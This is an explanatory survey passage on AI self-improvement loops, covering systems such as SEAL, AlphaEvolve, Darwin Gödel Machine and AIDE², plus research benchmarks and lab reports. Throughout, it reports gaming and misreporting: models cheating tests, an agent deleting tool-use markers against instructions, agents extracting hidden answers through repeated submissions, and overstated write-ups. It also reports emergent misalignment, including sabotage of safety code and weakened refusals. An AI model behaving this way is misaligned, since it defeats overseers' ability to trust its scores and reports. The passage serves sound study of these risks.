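Tests written as code don't drift, but a model can still earn reward by passing them without doing what they were meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 30.4% of runs on one set of AI research tasks and 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, the model could usually see the code that scored it.

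*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often models cheat on programming tasks. It changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to almost nothing. These figures come from 2025 models and tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they aren't estimates of how often current models cheat in ordinary use.

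Scores can also be misleading when a model hasn't found any trick. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used preferences from a frozen verifier to train models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, scores rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. On another, six combinations of model and verifier gained an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but lost 1.42 on 200 held-out questions.

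With so few questions, the loss could be due to chance. It is more telling that the gain seen during training didn't carry over. Even with correct preferences, models gained 6.67 points on the training questions and only 0.80 on the other questions, so the verifier's mistakes explain only part of the gap. When only pairs in which the verifier was confident about the preferred answer were kept, the average loss became a gain of 0.98 points.

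Yang and colleagues want an automatic evaluation layer to guide self-improvement, because fixed tests go out of date and human evaluation is slow. Lin's results show why this layer needs questions that the training loop never sees. A program can check for a widening gap between the training reward and the score on hidden tests, or between the scores from two reward models trained on different data.

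People can check for cheating by reading a random sample of highly rewarded answers. If 5% of them involve cheating, someone who reads 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they can recognise it. For essays and conversations, people can compare answers from the newest model with answers from an earlier round, without knowing which is which. If the reward has risen for several rounds but people prefer the old answers, the policy has probably over-optimised.

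### Changes in safety behaviour

A model can keep its knowledge and do its tasks honestly but become more willing to help with harmful ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful changes that arise as a system improves itself "misevolution", and examines changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and working procedures. Models trained on data they generated themselves, including Absolute Zero models, generally did worse on safety tests than the models they started from.

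Some of the largest changes happened without any training. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had collected a memory of its past work, even though its weights hadn't changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as references partly restored its refusal rate. One plausible explanation is that the memory consisted of successfully completed tasks, so it contained many examples of complying and few of refusing.

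The results for weights are harder to interpret. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning on harmless, ordinary data can weaken refusals. Some of the decline may therefore come from further training without safety examples, whoever wrote the data. A second series of models trained on human data, like Bhandari and Lingthep's, would help separate this effect from the effect of training on model-written data.

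A model that learns to cheat during training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In unrelated tests, it reasoned about hiding its goals, cooperated with malicious requests and, in 12% of runs on one test, tried to sabotage code for safety research.

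Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures were more effective: preventing the cheating, for example by penalising it, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. A model trained this way cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

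The researchers think that pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the link. Inoculation therefore limits the side effects of cheating but does not fix the flawed reward. Because the team gave the model both the knowledge and the opportunity to cheat, the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often training leads it to do so. In a self-training loop, successful cheats could enter the next round's training data as correct solutions.

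A program can look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of harmful requests, honesty tests and agent tasks after every round. The agent tasks are necessary because the Anthropic model would have passed a test made up only of conversations. The judge should be a frozen model from outside the loop. If the newest model grades itself, its standards may shift along with its behaviour.

People need to read only the cases in which the new model and the original behave differently, plus a small random sample in case the judge missed something. If behaviour changes on 3% of 500 prompts, they have 15 pairs of transcripts to compare, plus the sample.

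## Models that carry out their own improvement

In the training loops described so far, engineers designed each round and a fixed program carried it out. A language model that can write and run code can take over part of this work by reading the current version's results, proposing a change, testing it, and keeping it if the score rises. These systems have made real gains, but there is little evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement than its predecessor would have been.

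### The cycle

In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) finds the same cycle in several of these systems. A model proposes a change, a program runs the changed version, and an evaluation scores it. If the version is worth keeping, the program stores it and builds on it in the next round. People still set the goals, the tests and the budgets. The systems differ mainly in what they can change.

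| System | What it could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its own training examples and, in one experiment, the training settings | The fine-tuning method and the questions that scored each update |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some used to train its own language model | The language model and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code, such as its tools and working procedure | The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing which agent to modify |
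| AIDE² | An agent's code, such as its search strategy and memory | The language models, the budget, the rule for accepting changes and the agent that proposed them |

### Writing its own training examples

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the country. The model writes five sets of notes, and in one it might add that every older bridge in the country was shorter. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set, then asks each copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The researchers take the set that produced the best answers for each passage and fine-tune the original model to write notes like these.

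The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, in percent, after two rounds of learning to write notes with this system, SEAL.

| Fine-tuned on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the original model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

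Learning to write better notes raised the model's score by 7.3 points when it trained on one passage at a time, but by only 2.8 points when it trained on 200 passages together.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After it learned to choose them, its updates led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before. The attempts covered eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model this small could solve them with the best settings.

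SEAL still needs outside supervision because its reward depends on reference questions and answers about each passage. The model didn't see these questions while it wrote its notes, which limited its ability to game the reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context.

The gains shrank after the second round. When the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Each test of a set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because a program has to train a copy of the model and then question it. With 50 passages and five sets of notes for each, a round takes two to three hours if the tests run one at a time.

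In principle, a model could write any program for updating itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that both it and SEAL let the model specify only training data and settings. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes a more direct method, Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. Its accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 points, and it improved in eight consecutive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

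### Speeding up the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs and searches for better ones, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. A language model modifies some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses.

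Some of the programs that AlphaEvolve writes using Gemini help train Gemini itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. Faster training lets a company do more with the same chips, but it doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at finding such speedups.

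AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. In the mathematical work, some evaluators checked a condition only at selected points, and the system found programs that met the condition at those points but not elsewhere.

### Rewriting an agent's code

An agent consists of a language model and the program around it, and a coding agent can edit that program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test. They started with a simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round had four steps:

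1. A program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The second step comes close to detecting patterns in one's own performance, although a program produces the logs by running tests that people wrote.

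After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single lines and to make several attempts before choosing one. These changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used in the run, with the original agent scoring 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

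In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer pretending to use tools. Sometimes the model wrote out the results of tests that it had never run. The scoring program detected this using markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they left it visible.

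AIDE², from the company Weco, applies a similar method to agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a set of tasks within a fixed dollar budget, and receives only a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their average scores on hidden data, then rewrites the research agent's code. The rewrite replaces the current version only if its average score on the hidden data is higher.

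The outer loop ran for eight days without human intervention, proposing 99 rewrites and accepting seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The highest of 100 noisy grades is partly luck, so tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence. On four such tests, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. The gains extended to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four tests, so later rewrites didn't always help.

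The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one chooses among five strategies, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, mostly with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the number of steps so far and n_j is the number that used strategy j. After 20 steps, a strategy tried twice gets a bonus of 1.73, and one tried ten times gets 0.77, so neglected strategies get another chance. The final agent also replaces its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Some of the other additions are useless. One rule was supposed to guard against lucky scores, but on the held-out runs it never changed which solution the agent chose.

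Srikanth and colleagues tested for reward hacking on code for graphics chips, a kind of task the loop hadn't used. The agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured how much of the speedup remained in real training programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The final and human-built agents differed by only three of 38 cases, so the evidence is stronger for the fall during the run than for the advantage over the human-built agent.

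One rewrite affected the evaluation. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test if a single test failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch for this. The repair was legitimate, but it may explain some of the rise in the grade. It also means the agent's code could affect how the agent was scored, so another rewrite could have raised the grade without improving the agent.

### Whether the improved system is a better improver

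In the eight-day run, Weco's human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites of the research agent. The research agent got better, but Weco's agent stayed the same, so the run doesn't meet the usual definition of recursive self-improvement.

The matched test from *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* would measure recursion as a difference between scores on fresh tasks:

D = E[score of successor, late improver] − E[score of successor, early improver]

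E is the average over repeated runs. D is positive if the later system is the better improver.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of this, which they call the ignition test. They used the agent from step 47 as the improver in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs with the self-improved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether this was luck. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a proper comparison would cost too much.

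The test also doesn't compare the improved agent with the original, stripped-down version. That comparison would show whether eight days of improvement had made the agent better at making improvements. Weco instead compared it with the human-built agent because that agent had produced the improvements, which makes sense for deciding whether to replace it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides somewhat better evidence. In a comparison run, only the original agent modified the others. Progress in that run slowed early, while the full system, in which descendants also made modifications, kept improving. Both started from the same agent, so updating the improver seems to have helped. But the original agent was deliberately crude. Once it could edit single lines, it could modify its own code more easily, and that gain may not be repeatable.

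Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Work on the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to their system, found that coding performance and the ability to self-improve often don't match. Ren and colleagues explain that it guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. This measure is based on how well an agent's descendants do, since an agent with a mediocre score may be a good starting point for later changes.

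The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change how it chose or stored agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension that combines the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications in one program and lets the system edit both. The Decoder reports that this system gets better at finding ways to improve. Only matched comparisons can show how much the edits to the part that writes modifications helped.

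### Tests of research ability

Besides improving scores on a fixed test, a researcher has to find ideas worth testing and judge whether the results support them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, so the models being tested were in effect trying to invent a form of self-improvement.

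GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

These results come from a single method, which people published because it worked. Most ideas that human researchers try also fail. Measuring how far behind the models are would require giving the same budget to people who hadn't seen the method. The overstated write-ups may be the more serious problem for a system without human review, because later research would build on them.

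Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Kirgis's team included researchers from Princeton, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Buntz (2026) in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors graded the resulting papers and rejected both. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software had the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approach.

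Other tests give the agent a clearer goal. In PostTrainBench, agents get a base model and must train it to do well on standard tests. *AI R&D Automation*, a research summary, reports that human-tuned models score 51%, while models trained by the best agents of early 2026 score 25% to 28%. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent gets four hours on a graphics chip to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), an article about the test, reports that agents sometimes succeed but not reliably, and that results depend heavily on how much reasoning they can do. Most agents still don't change the core of the learning algorithm, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026).

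AI laboratories already use agents for some training of this kind. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

Anthropic had groups of agents look for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (accuracy with the method − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

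If the weak model scores 60%, the method 75% and training on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.75. Anthropic removed all correct labels from the agents' working environment and had the agents send their predictions to a server, which returned only the score. The agents still found ways to cheat. Repeated scores can reveal the answers, for example if an agent changes one prediction and sees whether the score rises. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated.

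### What the laboratories report

Research inside AI companies uses stronger models and far more computing power than these tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

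Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from the last figure that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. As an illustration, suppose that research output is proportional to

(code)^a × (other work)^(1−a)

If the exponent a is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa's estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. If half of the code in the example were padding, output would rise by a factor of only 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

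Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. According to *The Research Loop*, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These systems are strongest at research tasks with a clear score, such as this one. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened yet.

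Outside reviewers have found it hard to check such assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

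OpenAI introduced a self-improvement index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The index covers tasks such as debugging research systems and improving training methods. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. As Huxiu points out, OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so 57.9% doesn't mean the model can do 58% of AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

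OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than before. According to a company chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August. These spending figures measure how much work the agents do but don't show how much of it is useful.

Google's figures show why these measures can mislead. Huxiu reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes went through with little human involvement. The rest still needed a person to steer or contribute.

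### Why researchers disagree about acceleration

Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. Take a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the total research done so far, with

A = C^r

More efficient software allows more research in the same time, so C grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes

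2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades even though the AI is improving itself.

Srikanth and colleagues cite evidence that the same amount of progress requires ever more research spending. That alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because in this model a constant research effort produces slowing percentage growth for every value of r, including 2. Acceleration depends on whether the improved AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Researchers at METR published a note in July 2026 on whether such feedback could sustain itself.

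Sceptics can object that the model leaves out experiments. The available chips limit how much even a million AI researchers can learn from a training run, and ideas about large models often need large runs to test them. Huxiu describes a study called *RSI Tax*, in which checking the proposed changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost, so cheaper thinking would have saved little. If coding takes up 40% of a project's time, making it instantaneous speeds up the project by a factor of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

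They can also point out that most of the improvements AI systems have found are better tools, search strategies and faster routines, with a score to guide the search. Contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, credit AI with helping on four recent improvements. But people came up with deeper changes, such as the optimiser Muon, which cut training time by 21% in 2024. Agents did badly at this kind of open-ended work in the tests by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues. On this view, AI greatly increases the amount of engineering done, but computing power and people's ideas still determine the rate of progress.

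Those who expect acceleration can reply that the systems people describe keep changing. In about a year, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major new ideas, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. The models that failed the research tests were from mid-2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), wrote that AI systems could be able to design, build and train their successors "in the near future".

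Brilliant ideas may not be necessary, either, because small gains multiply. Fifty improvements of 2% each make a system 2.7 times as efficient, and agents can look for them day and night. Computing power is also less of a constraint than it seems, because more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. And if judging research is a skill like coding, it may improve with later models in the same way.

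The sceptics have the better evidence about what AI can do alone, because nobody has publicly shown a system that invents its own research direction, checks its conclusions honestly and produces a better researcher. That evidence doesn't show how long this will remain true. AI's engineering ability is rising rapidly, so it is risky to extrapolate from failures in 2026. But that rise is weak evidence about research judgment, which has no automatic score to train on.

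Waiting for faster progress in released models would be a slow way to detect a better improver, since such trends become visible only after the improvements have reached a model, as a July note by METR (2026) points out. Estimating AI's share in them also requires separating it from the effects of human research and additional computing power. Repeated ignition tests on fresh tasks could detect a better improver earlier, but Weco, for one, found their cost prohibitive.
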